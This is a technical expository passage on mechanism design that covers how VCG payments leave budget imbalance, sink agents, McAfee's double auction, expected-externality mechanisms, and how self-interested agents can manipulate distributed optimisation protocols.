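A group can balance its budget exactly by leaving one agent, called the *sink*, out of the decision and giving it all the payments. The other agents run the VCG mechanism among themselves. The sink cannot affect the outcome or the payments, so it has no reason to lie.

In the three-agent project, the values were 30, 20 and −40. If agent 3 is the sink, the other two both want the project, so they build it and pay nothing, and the group gains 10. If agent 1 is the sink, agents 2 and 3 decide not to build. Agent 3 is pivotal and pays 20, which goes to agent 1. Not building is inefficient, but the payment stays within the group, so the agents' utilities add up to 0. The agents are therefore better off in total than under the VCG mechanism, where the decision is efficient but their utilities add up to −20.

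Nath and Sandholm (2016), in *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*, proved that every deterministic mechanism that balances the budget exactly, makes honesty a dominant strategy and treats all options alike has at least one sink. They assume that each agent's value for each option can be anything in an open interval of width $M$.

The proof starts from an earlier result that any truthful mechanism of this kind must maximise a weighted sum of the reported values, with weights fixed in advance. The weights determine the payments, except for the terms $h_i$. If every weight is positive, there is a set of reports where a slight change in one agent's value leaves the decision the same but breaks budget balance, much as in the earlier argument about Groves payments. At least one weight must therefore be zero.

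This reasoning applies only when there are three or more options and the rule treats them alike. With only two options, an ordinary majority vote is truthful, requires no payments and ignores nobody, though a lukewarm majority can outvote a minority with much more at stake. A rule that builds a project only if everyone is in favour also has no sink, but it favours the status quo.

The best deterministic mechanism in the theorem's class has a single sink and gives everyone else equal weight. It chooses the option with the highest total value for the other agents, so any loss comes from the sink, whose values for two options can differ by at most $M$. The loss per agent is therefore at most $M/n$, which is 10% of $M$ for ten agents and 1% for a hundred. The total loss can still be close to $M$ however large the group is.

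Choosing the sink at random roughly halves the worst-case expected loss when there are two options, but doesn't improve the worst case when there are more options than agents. Nath and Sandholm also tested random sinks on real ratings of films and jokes, with groups of 10 to 210 people, and found losses 5 to 100 times smaller than the worst case. They then showed that tolerating some leftover money in order to use a better decision rule makes little difference if values are unrestricted. No deterministic truthful mechanism that treats options alike can make a weighted sum of the losses from leftover money and from worse decisions, per agent, shrink faster than in proportion to $1/n$.

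For some allocation problems, giving the payments to one agent, called a sink, wastes less value in the worst case than the best rebates do. Suppose 100 agents want 50 identical items. Moulin's best efficient mechanism can waste about 8% of the total value. If the group instead gives one arbitrary agent an item and all the proceeds from auctioning the other 49, the budget balances exactly and nobody loses by taking part. This wastes at most 1/50 of the total value, which happens if the favoured agent has no use for the item. The drawback is that someone has to choose the favoured agent.

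A designer who knows the possible types and their probabilities can also compute the best balanced mechanism. Linear programming does this efficiently if the mechanism may use lotteries and the number of agents is fixed. Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, asks whether a fast method also exists for deterministic mechanisms, even with just two agents.

### Dropping a trade

In markets, the VCG mechanism runs a deficit, so there is no surplus to return. Suppose three buyers value an item at 10, 8 and 6, and three sellers have costs of 1, 3 and 5. All three trades are worthwhile, with a total gain of 15. Under the VCG mechanism, each buyer pays 5 and each seller receives 6, so the centre loses 3.

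McAfee's double auction, published in 1992, avoids the deficit by cancelling the least valuable trade, in this case the one between the buyer at 6 and the seller at 5. The two remaining buyers pay 6 and the two remaining sellers receive 5, so the centre now gains 2. The remaining traders cannot influence these prices, because the excluded pair sets them. The excluded buyer could get back in by bidding 9, but would then displace the buyer at 8 and pay 8 for an item worth 6.

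The cancelled trade was worth only 1 of the 15. In general, with $q$ worthwhile trades, the least valuable one accounts for at most $1/q$ of the gain. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018) states that the mechanism is truthful and individually rational, never runs a deficit and achieves at least $1 - 1/q$ of the possible gain. McAfee's full rule cancels the least valuable trade only when it cannot find a suitable single price from the bids of the best buyer and seller left out of the $q$ trades. With one buyer and one seller, nobody else can set the price, so the only trade is lost.

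The guaranteed gain includes the centre's money. If three buyers each value the item at 10 and three sellers each have a cost of 0, two trades take place, each buyer pays 10 and the sellers receive nothing, so the centre keeps all 20. *SBBA* (2016) raises this objection and presents a single-price variant in which all the money stays with the traders. In the first example, the third buyer would drop out and set a price of 6 for both sides, and a lottery would pick two of the three sellers. The expected gain is then 12, because a low-cost seller may lose the lottery. *MUDA* (2017) achieves exact balance in markets where each person trades several units.

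Cancelling a trade sacrifices little of the possible gain in large, evenly matched markets. In the simulations in *Concurrent Auctions Across The Supply Chain* (2011) with 25 buyers and 25 sellers, every double auction tested achieved more than 99% of the possible gain. When buyers greatly outnumbered sellers, McAfee's auction did about 5% worse than an alternative that cancels the trade only some of the time and balances the budget on average.

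### Honesty on average

The remaining approach keeps the efficient decision and exact balance but requires only Bayesian truthfulness. Arrow, and d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, developed it independently in the 1970s. A Groves payment gives agent $i$ the value that the others actually get from the outcome. The *expected-externality mechanism* instead gives $i$ the value that the others can be expected to get, in light of $i$'s report alone:

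$$\Phi_i(\hat\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}}\Bigl[\sum_{j \neq i} v_j\bigl(x^*(\hat\theta_i, \theta_{-i}), \theta_j\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the type that agent $i$ reports, $v_j(x, \theta_j)$ is the value of outcome $x$ to agent $j$ when its type is $\theta_j$, and the average is over the others' possible types. Each agent also contributes an equal share of what every other agent receives, so the payment is

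$$p_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \Phi_j(\hat\theta_j) - \Phi_i(\hat\theta_i)$$

These payments always sum to zero. Agent $j$ receives $\Phi_j$, and the other $n-1$ agents each pay $1/(n-1)$ of it.

Honest reporting is best for the same reason as with Groves payments, but only on average. Agent $i$ cannot affect the first term of its payment, and the rest of its expected utility is the expected total value of the outcome, which an honest report maximises.

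The argument requires that the other agents report honestly, that agent $i$ shares the beliefs used to calculate $\Phi_i$, and that types are independent. Without independence, agent $i$ could infer something about the others' types from its own true type, and its expectations would differ from those used to calculate the payment for a false report.

The two-agent project, which no Groves payments could balance, shows how this works. Each agent values the project at 1 or −1 with equal probability, and they build only if both values are 1. An agent who reports 1 gives the other an expected value of ½, since the project then goes ahead half the time, while an agent who reports −1 gives the other 0. So the agent who reported −1 pays ½ to the other if their reports differ, and nobody pays if they match.

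An agent with a value of −1 therefore expects to lose ¼, even though the project never goes ahead when that agent reports honestly. If it could stay out and get 0, it would. Before learning its type, each agent expects to gain ¼ and would sign up, so the mechanism suits groups that can commit early. Once agents know their types, fixed transfers can sometimes restore individual rationality. They fail for the buyer and seller with uniform values between 0 and 1, where a buyer with a value of 0 expects to pay 1/3 and never gets the item. The seller always expects to gain at least 1/6 and could hand that over, but the buyer would still be 1/6 short, which is the subsidy Myerson and Satterthwaite found to be necessary. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) cites a 1987 result that several partners who own a single object in roughly equal shares can allocate it efficiently without any of them expecting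 to lose.

The two-agent project also shows how much the incentive to report truthfully depends on the agents' beliefs. Suppose an agent with a value of −1 reports 1. It gains ½ in payments, but it loses 1 if the other agent also reports 1 and the project goes ahead. If it thinks the other agent is equally likely to report 1 or −1, its expected gain from lying is zero. If it thinks −1 is even slightly more likely, it expects to gain by lying. Cavallo warns that serious incentive problems can also arise if the centre builds its model of the agents by running the mechanism repeatedly.

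In *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity*, Odahara (2026) balances the budget by relying on bidders' pessimism instead of shared beliefs. Before the bidding, the centre announces several payment rules, one of which it will apply afterwards, and the bidders don't know how likely each rule is. Suppose three bidders bid 9, 6 and 1 in a second-price auction. Under rule A, bidder 1 pays 6 and the other two get 3 each. Under rule B, nobody pays or receives anything. Payments sum to zero under both rules, and each bidder's worst case is the same as in the ordinary auction, so bidders who judge the set of rules only by its worst case have no reason to lie.

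A less pessimistic bidder does have a reason to bid higher. If bidder 2 thinks rule A might apply, bidding 8 instead of 6 would raise its rebate from 3 to 4 at no cost, since it would still lose the auction. Odahara shows that if everyone knows the exact probabilities and every rule has some chance of applying, this method can balance only payments that were already balanced.

### The trade-offs side by side

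In this table, $M$ is the width of the range of possible values and $q$ is the number of worthwhile trades. Individual rationality is judged once agents know their own types.

| Mechanism | Efficiency | Truthfulness | Balance | Individual rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | Full | Dominant-strategy | Surplus in auctions and projects, deficit in trade | Yes in auctions and trade, not always in projects |
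| Cavallo's rebates, single item | Full | Dominant-strategy | Surplus of $2(v_2-v_3)/n$ | Yes |
| Best worst-case rebates, single item | Full | Dominant-strategy | Surplus of at most $(n-1)/(2^{n-1}-1)$ of the price | Yes |
| Guo's rebates, public project | Full | Dominant-strategy | Surplus, vanishing very slowly as a share of welfare | Not guaranteed |
| One sink agent | Loses up to $M$ in total | Dominant-strategy | Exact | Not guaranteed |
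| McAfee's double auction | Loses at most $1/q$ of the gain | Dominant-strategy | Surplus or exact | Yes |
| Expected externality | Full | Bayesian, with shared beliefs and independent types | Exact | Not guaranteed |
| Odahara's menu, second-price auction | Full | Dominant-strategy, if agents consider only the worst case | Exact | Yes |

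## Does spreading the computation over many rounds avoid the budget problem?

In most of the mechanisms so far, the centre collects complete reports and solves the whole problem itself. The agents could instead compute the outcome together by exchanging messages over many rounds, then settle the payments at the end. This would be an *indirect mechanism*, in which agents send messages other than reports of their types. Tanaka, Farokhi and Langbort (2015), in *Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws*, give several reasons to want one: the problem may be too large for one computer, agents may find it hard to identify their own cost functions, and reporting a complete cost function gives up all privacy.

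Spreading the computation over many rounds does not solve the budget problem. If the protocol is efficient and each agent is willing to follow it whatever the others' types, the final payments must be Groves payments, which leave the same surplus or deficit as before.

### Why the imbalance returns

A protocol gives each agent a program that takes the agent's type as input and determines every message the agent sends. An agent can run a different program instead. Following the protocol is an *ex post equilibrium* if, whatever the agents' types, each agent does best by following it when the others do.

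Suppose a protocol reaches the efficient outcome in an ex post equilibrium. The centre can always replace it with a direct mechanism in which agents report their types, and the centre runs all the prescribed programs itself and applies the resulting outcome and payments. This follows from the *revelation principle*, which also extends Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem to haggling.

In the new mechanism, honest reporting is a dominant strategy, which is a stronger guarantee than the protocol itself provided. Suppose the other agents report false types. The centre runs their programs on those types, so agent $i$ faces exactly what it would face in the protocol if those types were true and the others followed the rules. The ex post condition covers every combination of types, including this one, so $i$ still does best by reporting honestly.

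This step requires *private values*, meaning that an agent's value for an outcome depends only on its own type. If bidders for an oil field each had different evidence about how much oil it contains, one bidder's false report would not change the actual amount, and honesty would only be an ex post equilibrium.

The direct mechanism is efficient and dominant-strategy truthful, so it must use Groves payments if types can vary enough. For every combination of types, the protocol's payments equal the direct mechanism's, so the protocol has the same imbalance. Parkes and Shneidman (2004) remark more generally in *Distributed Implementations of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms* that an ex post equilibrium can implement only what some dominant-strategy truthful direct mechanism can. So if two agents can't balance the budget for a project by sending one report each, they can't do it in a thousand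 rounds of negotiation either. To balance it, they would have to accept an inefficient decision or a weaker incentive for honesty, such as one that holds only on average over the other agent's possible types.

### Groves payments for programs

Tanaka and colleagues prove a version of this result directly for protocols. In their setting, a decision $z$ costs agent $i$ an amount $c_i(z)$, and the agent wants to minimise its cost plus its payment. The *indirect Groves payment* is

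$$p_i = h_i + \sum_{j \neq i} c_j(z)$$

where $z$ is the decision the protocol reaches and $h_i$ depends only on the other agents' programs. Agent $i$ pays this amount if it runs a program that the protocol prescribes for some type, even if that isn't its own type. If it runs a program that no honest agent would run, it must pay at least this amount.

As with ordinary Groves payments, agent $i$'s cost plus its payment equals everyone's total cost plus $h_i$. The prescribed programs minimise this sum, so these payments are sufficient for an ex post equilibrium. The proof requires the protocol to be *single fault tolerant*, meaning the decision stays feasible when any one agent deviates. Otherwise an agent might push the group to an infeasible decision whose total cost is below the feasible minimum.

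The converse, that no other payments work, assumes that each agent's cost function could be any quadratic. The proof adapts Green and Laffont's argument about nearly indifferent types, using a type for agent $i$ whose costs almost cancel the others' costs.

This assumption fits poorly with the algorithms Tanaka and colleagues consider, which need every agent's cost to be convex (bowl-shaped). To cancel the others' convex costs, agent $i$'s own cost would have to curve the other way. Holmstrom's theorem largely resolves this problem. A weighted average of two convex costs is also convex, so convex costs form a smoothly connected set, at least when the possible decisions are bounded. The revelation principle then extends his result to protocols.

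A protocol gives the centre one new option, which is to fine an agent for behaviour that no honest type would show. These fines can discourage cheating, but they can't balance the budget, because nobody pays them in equilibrium.

### Two agents share one unit

Tanaka and colleagues give an example in which two agents divide one unit of a resource. An agent that receives an amount $z$ has a cost of $(z-1)^2$, so each would like the whole unit. Tanaka and colleagues divide the unit with an algorithm called *dual decomposition*. The centre announces a price, and each agent requests the amount that minimises its own cost plus the price of that amount. The centre raises the price if the requests total more than one unit and lowers it if they total less. These steps repeat until the requests match the supply.

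At a price of $\lambda$, an honest agent requests $1 - \lambda/2$. The two requests add up to one unit when the price is 1, so each agent gets half.

The obvious payment rule charges each agent this clearing price for the amount it receives. An honest agent then has a cost of 1/4 and pays 1/2, for a total of 3/4. Now suppose agent 1 requests 1/3 in every round, whatever the price. The price settles at 2/3, where agent 2 requests the remaining 2/3. Agent 1's own cost rises to 4/9, but it pays only 2/9, so its total falls to 2/3. Like a large buyer, it gains by requesting less to keep the price down. Agent 2's total also falls, from 3/4 to 5/9. The centre loses, collecting 2/3 instead of 1.

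VCG payments remove the incentive to do this. If agent 1 were absent, agent 2 would get the whole unit and bear no cost. With agent 1 present and honest, agent 2 gets half a unit and bears a cost of 1/4, so agent 1 pays 1/4. If agent 1 requests 1/3 instead, agent 2's cost and agent 1's payment both fall to 1/9, but agent 1 saves less on the payment than its own cost rises.

| Payment rule | Agent 1's request | Own cost | Payment | Total |
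|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing price | Honest (1/2) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Clearing price | Always 1/3 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/3 |
| VCG | Honest (1/2) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| VCG | Always 1/3 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 5/9 |

When both agents are honest, the centre keeps 1/2. If the centre is selling the unit, this is ordinary revenue. If the agents own the unit jointly, the payments double what the decision costs them, from 1/2 to 1.

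Other choices of $h_i$ can't fix this in general. Suppose agent $i$'s ideal amount is $m_i$ instead of 1, and only $i$ knows it. The lowest total cost is then $(m_1 + m_2 - 1)^2/2$, which contains the product $m_1 m_2$, so Laffont and Maskin's test rules out balance. With three or more agents sharing the unit, every term in the corresponding formula leaves out at least one agent, so the budget can balance. Whether balance is possible depends on the number of agents, not the number of rounds.

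### How VCG payments relate to prices

The VCG payment in this example is half what the clearing price would charge. Tanaka and colleagues explain the difference by showing that the VCG payment adds up the clearing prices that the other agents would face as agent $i$'s share grows from zero to its final size. If agent 1's share is fixed at $x$, agent 2 will take the remaining $1-x$ at a price of $2x$. Agent 1's payment is therefore

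$$\int_0^{1/2} 2x\,dx = \frac{1}{4}$$

Agent 1 pays almost nothing for the first small part of its share and a price of 1 only for the last. Under the clearing-price rule, it would instead pay the final price for the whole share.

In a large market, one agent's share hardly affects the price, so VCG payments are close to payments at the clearing price. Suppose 100 agents with the same cost function share 50 units. The clearing price is still 1, and it would be about 0.99 if one agent took nothing. Each agent's VCG payment is then about 0.497, compared with 0.5 at the clearing price. Charging the clearing price is therefore almost truthful here, but the centre still collects a surplus of nearly 50, the market value of everything it hands out.

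### Honesty is no longer dominant

A protocol with indirect Groves payments has the same imbalance as a direct mechanism but offers a weaker guarantee of honesty. In another example from Tanaka and colleagues, two agents must agree on a number $z$. Agent 1's cost is $(z-1)^2$ and agent 2's is $(z-2)^2$, and each agent pays the other's cost, with $h_i = 0$. Agent 2 behaves during the rounds as if its cost were $(z-3)^2$ but reports its true cost of the outcome at the end.

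If agent 1 is honest, they settle on 2. Agent 1 bears a cost of 1 and pays nothing, because 2 is agent 2's true ideal. If agent 1 instead acts as if its cost were $z^2$, they settle on 1.5. Agent 1 then bears a cost of 0.25 and pays 0.25, for a total of 0.5, which is half its total when honest.

This couldn't happen in a direct mechanism, where agent 2 sends one cost function and the centre uses it for both the decision and the payments. If agent 2 reported $(z-3)^2$, agent 1's total would be 2 if it reported honestly and 2.5 if it reported $z^2$. In the protocol, agent 2 can use one cost function during the rounds and another at the end, and agent 1 may do better by correcting for the inconsistency. Tanaka and colleagues cite a general result that honesty can be dominant in an indirect mechanism only if everything an agent could do is what some honest type would do. Protocols rarely meet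 this condition, because an agent can run almost any program.

In *M-DPOP*, Petcu, Faltings and Parkes (2008) repeat Parkes and Shneidman's remark that this weaker guarantee seems to be the necessary "cost of decentralization". An agent does not need to know the others' types, but it must trust them to follow the protocol.

### Stopping after a finite number of rounds

Algorithms like dual decomposition approach the best decision gradually and usually never reach it exactly, so some agent may be able to gain a little by deviating wherever they stop. A mechanism is *epsilon-incentive compatible* if no agent can gain more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ by deviating while the others are honest. A protocol is *asymptotically incentive compatible* if the possible gain shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

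Tanaka and colleagues prove that indirect Groves payments achieve this whenever the protocol is single fault tolerant and its total cost converges to the minimum. Let $C^*$ be the lowest feasible total cost, and suppose the total cost is at most $C^* + \varepsilon$ after $n$ rounds of honest behaviour. An honest agent's cost plus payment is then at most $C^* + \varepsilon + h_i$. If the agent deviates, the decision is still feasible, so the total cost is at least $C^*$ and the agent's cost plus payment is at least $C^* + h_i$. The agent can therefore gain at most $\varepsilon$ by deviating.

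So an agent can gain at most the amount by which the algorithm falls short of the optimum. In the example with one unit, if the process stopped early at a split of 0.6 and 0.4, the total cost would be 0.52 instead of 0.50, and neither agent could have saved more than 0.02 by deviating.

To guarantee a given $\varepsilon$ in advance, the centre must set enough rounds for every possible combination of types, so it has to know how slowly the algorithm might converge. In an earlier conference version, *A Faithful Distributed Implementation of Dual Decomposition and Average Consensus Algorithms* (2013), Tanaka and colleagues use a stopping rule instead. In each round, the centre uses the agents' messages to calculate upper and lower bounds on the optimal cost, and it stops when the bounds are close enough.

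The result is much less useful when the optimum is hard to compute. In *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, Nisan and Ronen (2007) point out that VCG mechanisms are infeasible for complex problems such as combinatorial auctions, where bidders value combinations of items, because they need optimal outcomes. If the best practical algorithm always falls short by some margin, more rounds won't remove the incentive to deviate.

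Some protocols also can't guarantee a feasible decision. Tanaka and colleagues consider robots that want to meet at one point, where each robot's cost is the squared distance from its starting position. In every round, each robot moves its proposed position towards those of its neighbours, but a selfish robot might stand still and wait for the others to come to it. After a finite number of rounds, the robots are close together but not in exactly the same place, so the decision is never quite feasible. The centre therefore works out in advance how close they should be by the end and charges them all a large penalty if they are further apart.

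The robots face the same problem as the group that had to agree on an estimate, where the budget can balance with three or more agents. With starting positions of 0, 3 and 6, the payments that Tanaka and colleagues propose approach 9, 18 and 9, so the centre collects 36. Adding the balancing $h_i$ from the estimation example would change the payments to 3, −6 and 3, so the budget would balance in the limit. The robots would have to tell the centre where they started, which would remove the privacy that the protocol gave them. But each robot's report would affect only the other robots' payments, so no robot would have a reason to lie.

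### Who computes the payments?

With $N$ agents, VCG payments require solving $N+1$ optimisation problems instead of one, so Tanaka and colleagues rerun dual decomposition with each agent left out in turn. They note that skipping these reruns and setting $h_i$ to zero would leave the mechanism just as truthful but change how much the agents pay.

When the agents do the computing, the extra problems also create a new way to cheat. Parkes and Shneidman consider a second-price auction in which the bidders work out the winner themselves. Each bidder wants to understate the highest bid among the others, since this improves its chance of winning and lowers its price. More generally, an agent wants the group to find a poor solution to the problem that leaves it out, because it pays nothing if the others seem unable to do any better without it.

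Groves payments with $h_i = 0$ avoid this problem, because the centre needs only the best decision overall, and every agent wants the group to find it. But the centre then pays each agent the total value that the others receive, so it loses $(n-1)W$. In the three-agent project, where $W$ is 10, the centre would lose 20 instead of collecting 30. Agents therefore have a reason to distort the $h_i$ term that prevents a deficit. Parkes and Shneidman's remedies include dividing the work so that agents compute only what they have no reason to distort, and giving the same calculation to several agents and punishing any who disagree.

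M-DPOP protects the calculation by preventing each agent from interfering with the version of the problem that excludes it. Petcu and colleagues designed the algorithm for tasks such as scheduling meetings, in which each agent cares about only a few of the decisions. Agents exchange messages with others who share an interest in a decision, and the only central institution is a bank that receives the payments.

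Solving every extra problem, each of which excludes one agent, from scratch would make the work grow with the square of the number of agents instead of in proportion to it. M-DPOP reuses the parts of the main calculation that the excluded agent couldn't have influenced. In experiments on scheduling meetings, this saved up to 87% of the extra work. In less structured problems, it saved almost 100% when few decisions were linked and about 20% when most were.

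M-DPOP never runs a deficit, but the bank's share was as much as 35% of the total utility in some of the problems. Petcu and colleagues suggest that rebates like Cavallo's could reduce the loss, but leave the details to future work.

### Auctions that reach VCG payments over many rounds

Auctioneers may use many rounds in a combinatorial auction because valuing even one combination of items can take a bidder a lot of effort, and prices help bidders see which combinations are worth considering. *A Bayesian Clearing Mechanism for Combinatorial Auctions* (Brero and Lahaie, 2018) describes an auction that announces prices, asks each bidder which combination it prefers at those prices, and adjusts the prices until supply matches demand.

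If bidders paid the final prices, they could gain by understating their demand, as agent 1 did when sharing one unit. Brero and Lahaie solve this, as earlier auctions did, by keeping $n+1$ sets of prices, one for all the bidders and one for each group with a single bidder left out. The auctioneer can then calculate VCG payments at the end, and bidding honestly in every round is an ex post equilibrium. As in other VCG auctions, the payments leave a surplus, which the seller keeps as revenue.

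Iterative auctions can still require bidders to report their whole valuations, because finding the efficient allocation takes an exponential amount of communication in the worst case. The auction in Brero, Lubin and Seuken's *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (2021) limits the number of questions, for example to 500 per bidder. It uses machine learning to predict each bidder's values for combinations it hasn't asked about and to choose the next questions. It also asks questions to help find the best allocation with each bidder left out in turn, because the payments depend on those allocations.

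The auction calculates VCG payments from the values that bidders report, not from its own predictions, and it never runs a deficit. In simulations of a spectrum auction with 98 licences and 10 bidders, it achieved 96.4% of the possible value, compared with 94.2% for the widely used combinatorial clock auction. But it can't guarantee an efficient allocation, so the exact argument for honest bidding doesn't apply, and Brero and colleagues rely partly on simulations to show that manipulation is difficult.

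### Different behaviour in different runs

Running the algorithm $N+1$ times also lets an agent behave differently in each run. Zhong and Angeli (2025), in *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks*, study agents who put their own payoff first but will harm others when doing so doesn't reduce that payoff. The agents run a distributed algorithm once with everyone and once with each agent left out. For each run, a central authority takes the median of the agents' submitted answers. It then asks the agents what these outcomes would cost them and calculates VCG payments.

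Suppose agent 2 claims an enormous negative cost in the run that leaves out agent 1. The group then appears far better off without agent 1, so agent 1 has to make an enormous payment. Agent 2's own payment doesn't change, so it can do this for free. Zhong and Angeli prove that if every agent behaves like this, then in the only equilibria, all but one agent quit and the remaining agent chooses the outcome alone.

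To prevent this, the authority collects each agent's gradients (the slopes of its cost function at the points it visits) and checks whether a single convex function could have produced them all. If not, it calculates the smallest correction that would make them consistent and charges the agent a penalty that grows with the correction. The penalty is always greater than 1, while $\varepsilon$ is less than 1, so an agent never gains from behaving inconsistently.

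Gradients don't show whether an agent has lowered its reported costs by a constant in one of the runs. A second check limits such misreporting, so the other agents can take away at most what an agent gains by taking part, plus a small error. The extra charges would still go to the authority and increase the surplus. Zhong and Angeli acknowledge that VCG payments don't guarantee budget balance, and their mechanism isn't designed to restore it.

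Zhong and Angeli describe honesty as approximately dominant, which seems to conflict with the example where lying halved agent 1's total. But their theorem requires each agent to choose its cost functions before the algorithm starts and then follow the algorithm faithfully, so the agent is essentially reporting a type. Their proof also assumes that agents avoid anything that might trigger the gradient check. The theorem doesn't cover agents who change their behaviour from round to round, a case they leave to future work.

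### A protocol in which one side absorbs the deficit

VCG payments also have to be funded when the agents are trading partners. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li, 2026) combines these payments with a protocol that helps a retailer and a supplier agree on a delivery plan. In each round, a coordinator proposes a plan and a set of prices, and software on each side replies with that side's preferred plan. If both sides' utilities are concave, the replies converge to the plan with the greatest total value.

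In their example, the retailer's usual orders cost the retailer 220 dollars and the supplier 610. The best joint plan costs the retailer 250 and the supplier 460. The supplier saves 150 and the retailer spends an extra 30, for a total gain of 120. Under the VCG mechanism, the supplier would pay 30 for the retailer's extra cost, and the retailer would receive 150 for the supplier's saving. This leaves a deficit of 120, equal to the whole gain, as in the trade between a buyer and a seller.

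Here the retailer runs the mechanism, so it would owe the 150 to itself. The only money that changes hands is the supplier's 30, and no outside subsidy is needed. The retailer breaks even and the supplier keeps the whole gain of 120.

Bergemann and colleagues suggest the retailer could claim a share by adding a fixed activity fee. With a fee of 50, the supplier pays 80 and has a net gain of 70, while the retailer gains 50. The fee doesn't change which plan is best, so it doesn't affect the supplier's honesty. But the retailer doesn't know how much the supplier would gain. If it sets the fee above 120, the supplier will refuse, and both sides will lose the benefit of the better plan.

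The arrangement balances the budget because it no longer enforces honest reporting by the retailer. The supplier's payment depends on the retailer's reported costs, and the payment rule does not stop the retailer from exaggerating them. If the retailer claimed that the new plan cost it 80 more instead of 30, it would collect the same 80 without announcing a fee. Bergemann and colleagues describe the fee as a constant added to the retailer's stated value for its usual orders, and acknowledge that a participant who also runs the mechanism may lack credibility.

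They also state that honesty is a dominant strategy for the supplier, even though the protocol has many rounds. The supplier submits its software in advance, which they treat as equivalent to reporting a utility function. This holds if the software answers every query by maximising the same fixed function, but a program that adapted its answers to the retailer's earlier replies would not be equivalent to any report.

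## What changes when agents can adjust at every round?

The supplier in the delivery-plan protocol hands over its software before the first round, which fixes its behaviour for the whole run. Most iterative algorithms require no such commitment, so each agent can watch the others and choose its next message accordingly. This undermines several steps of the proof that honesty is best under the VCG mechanism.

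### The game that an algorithm creates

When self-interested agents run an iterative algorithm, they play a *multi-stage game*. In every round, each agent sends a message, which might be a request, a gradient or a set of model parameters. Agent $i$'s *history* is everything it has seen so far, including its own earlier messages. Its *strategy* is a plan that gives a message for every type it might have and every history it might face, even histories that would never arise among honest agents. It wants to maximise its total payoff over all $T$ rounds:

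$$U_i = v_i(x_T) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{i,t}$$

Here $x_T$ is the final outcome and $p_{i,t}$ is the agent's payment in round $t$. Chen and Wang use a payoff of this form, with payments in every round. Tanaka and colleagues use a single payment at the end, so they must assume that no agent can drop out partway to avoid it.

Even a small game of this kind allows very many strategies. Suppose two agents each choose between two messages in each of three rounds, and both see all past messages. There is one possible history before the first round, 4 before the second and 16 before the third. A strategy specifies a message for each of these 21 histories, so an agent of a given type has $2^{21}$ strategies, or about two million, compared with two in a one-shot mechanism.

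### Pulling an average towards yourself

Chen and Wang give an example in which an agent can easily manipulate the outcome and gain a lot by doing so. As in the earlier estimation problem, each of $N$ agents has a private mean $m_i$ and bears a cost of $(x - m_i)^2$ from the common estimate $x$. The agents use *distributed gradient descent*, in which they repeatedly average their estimates with their neighbours' and take a step down their own private gradient, here $2(x - m_i)$. Nobody pays anything. If everyone is honest, the estimates settle at the average of the means, where the gradients cancel out.

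Now suppose agent $i$ multiplies its gradient by $a > 1$ in every round. The gradients then cancel at

$$x = \frac{a\,m_i + \sum_{j \neq i} m_j}{a + N - 1}$$

This is the average the group would reach if it contained $a$ copies of agent $i$. The distance between the estimate and $m_i$ is multiplied by $N/(a+N-1)$. With five agents and $a = 2$, the distance falls to 5/6 of its original value, and agent $i$'s squared error falls to $(5/6)^2$, or about 69%, of its original value. The group's average squared error rises by $(1/6)^2$ times the squared distance between $m_i$ and the true average.

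For example, suppose the private means are 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1:

| Agent | Private mean | Squared error if all are honest ($x = 4$) | Squared error if agent 1 doubles its gradient ($x = 5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 36 | 25 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | 16 |
| Average | 4 | 10 | 11 |

Agent 1 gains 11 and the others lose 16 in total. In Chen and Wang's setting, the agents see only noisy gradients, but the manipulator still benefits once the algorithm has run long enough. A larger multiplier always brings the limit closer to agent 1's mean, so no multiplier is best.

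When agents reported their means only once, payments could keep them honest and still sum to zero. If agent 1 doubles its gradients, however, it behaves like an agent with the same mean who minds errors twice as much, and the budget can't balance if agents also have private information about how much they mind errors. Zhong and Angeli's gradient check would not catch this lie, because the doubled gradients belong to another convex cost function, $2(x-10)^2$.

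### Influence over $h_i$

In the one-shot proof, agent $i$ can ignore the term $h_i$ because the others' reports are fixed. In a multi-stage game, only the others' strategies are fixed, and their messages can respond to $i$'s earlier ones. If the centre calculates $h_i$ from messages that do, $i$ can change it.

In the earlier example, robots start at 0, 3 and 6 and want to meet at one point. The balancing payments use $h_1 = -\tfrac{2}{3}(m_2 - m_3)^2$, which is −6 if the centre knows where robots 2 and 3 started. The centre might instead use their proposed positions after one round of averaging, in which robot 2 moves to the average of all three positions and robots 1 and 3 each move a third of the way towards robot 2. If robot 1 is honest, robots 2 and 3 are then at 3 and 5, and $h_1$ is −2.67. If robot 1 claims to start at −3, they are at 2 and 5, and $h_1$ is −6.

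The lie moves the meeting point from 3 to 2, which raises the total cost from 18 to 21 but lowers $h_1$ by 3.33. Robot 1's cost plus its payment equals the total cost plus $h_1$, so this sum falls from 15.33 to 15. If the centre had used the true starting positions, the same lie would have raised the sum from 12 to 15.

Tanaka and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating $h_i$ from a separate run in which agent $i$ sends nothing. This works if the others follow the protocol. But another agent could threaten to change its behaviour in the separate run to inflate $i$'s payment unless $i$ asks for less in the main one. That agent may lose nothing by carrying out the threat, so $i$ might do better to give in than to be honest.

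### What early messages give away

When agents submit sealed reports, they can't see each other's reports in time to use them. In an iterative algorithm, an agent can learn from early messages how to manipulate later rounds.

When two agents shared one unit at the clearing price, agent 1 gained by always requesting 1/3. If it requests $x$, the price settles at $2x$ and its total cost is $(1-x)^2 + 2x^2$, which is lowest at $x = 1/3$. To work this out, agent 1 needs to know agent 2's cost function, which it would have to guess in a one-shot mechanism. Here, an honest agent 2 whose ideal amount is $m$ requests $m - \lambda/2$ at a price of $\lambda$, so a single request reveals $m$. Even if agent 1 sees only the prices, it can infer agent 2's request from how they change, provided it knows the centre's rule for adjusting them.

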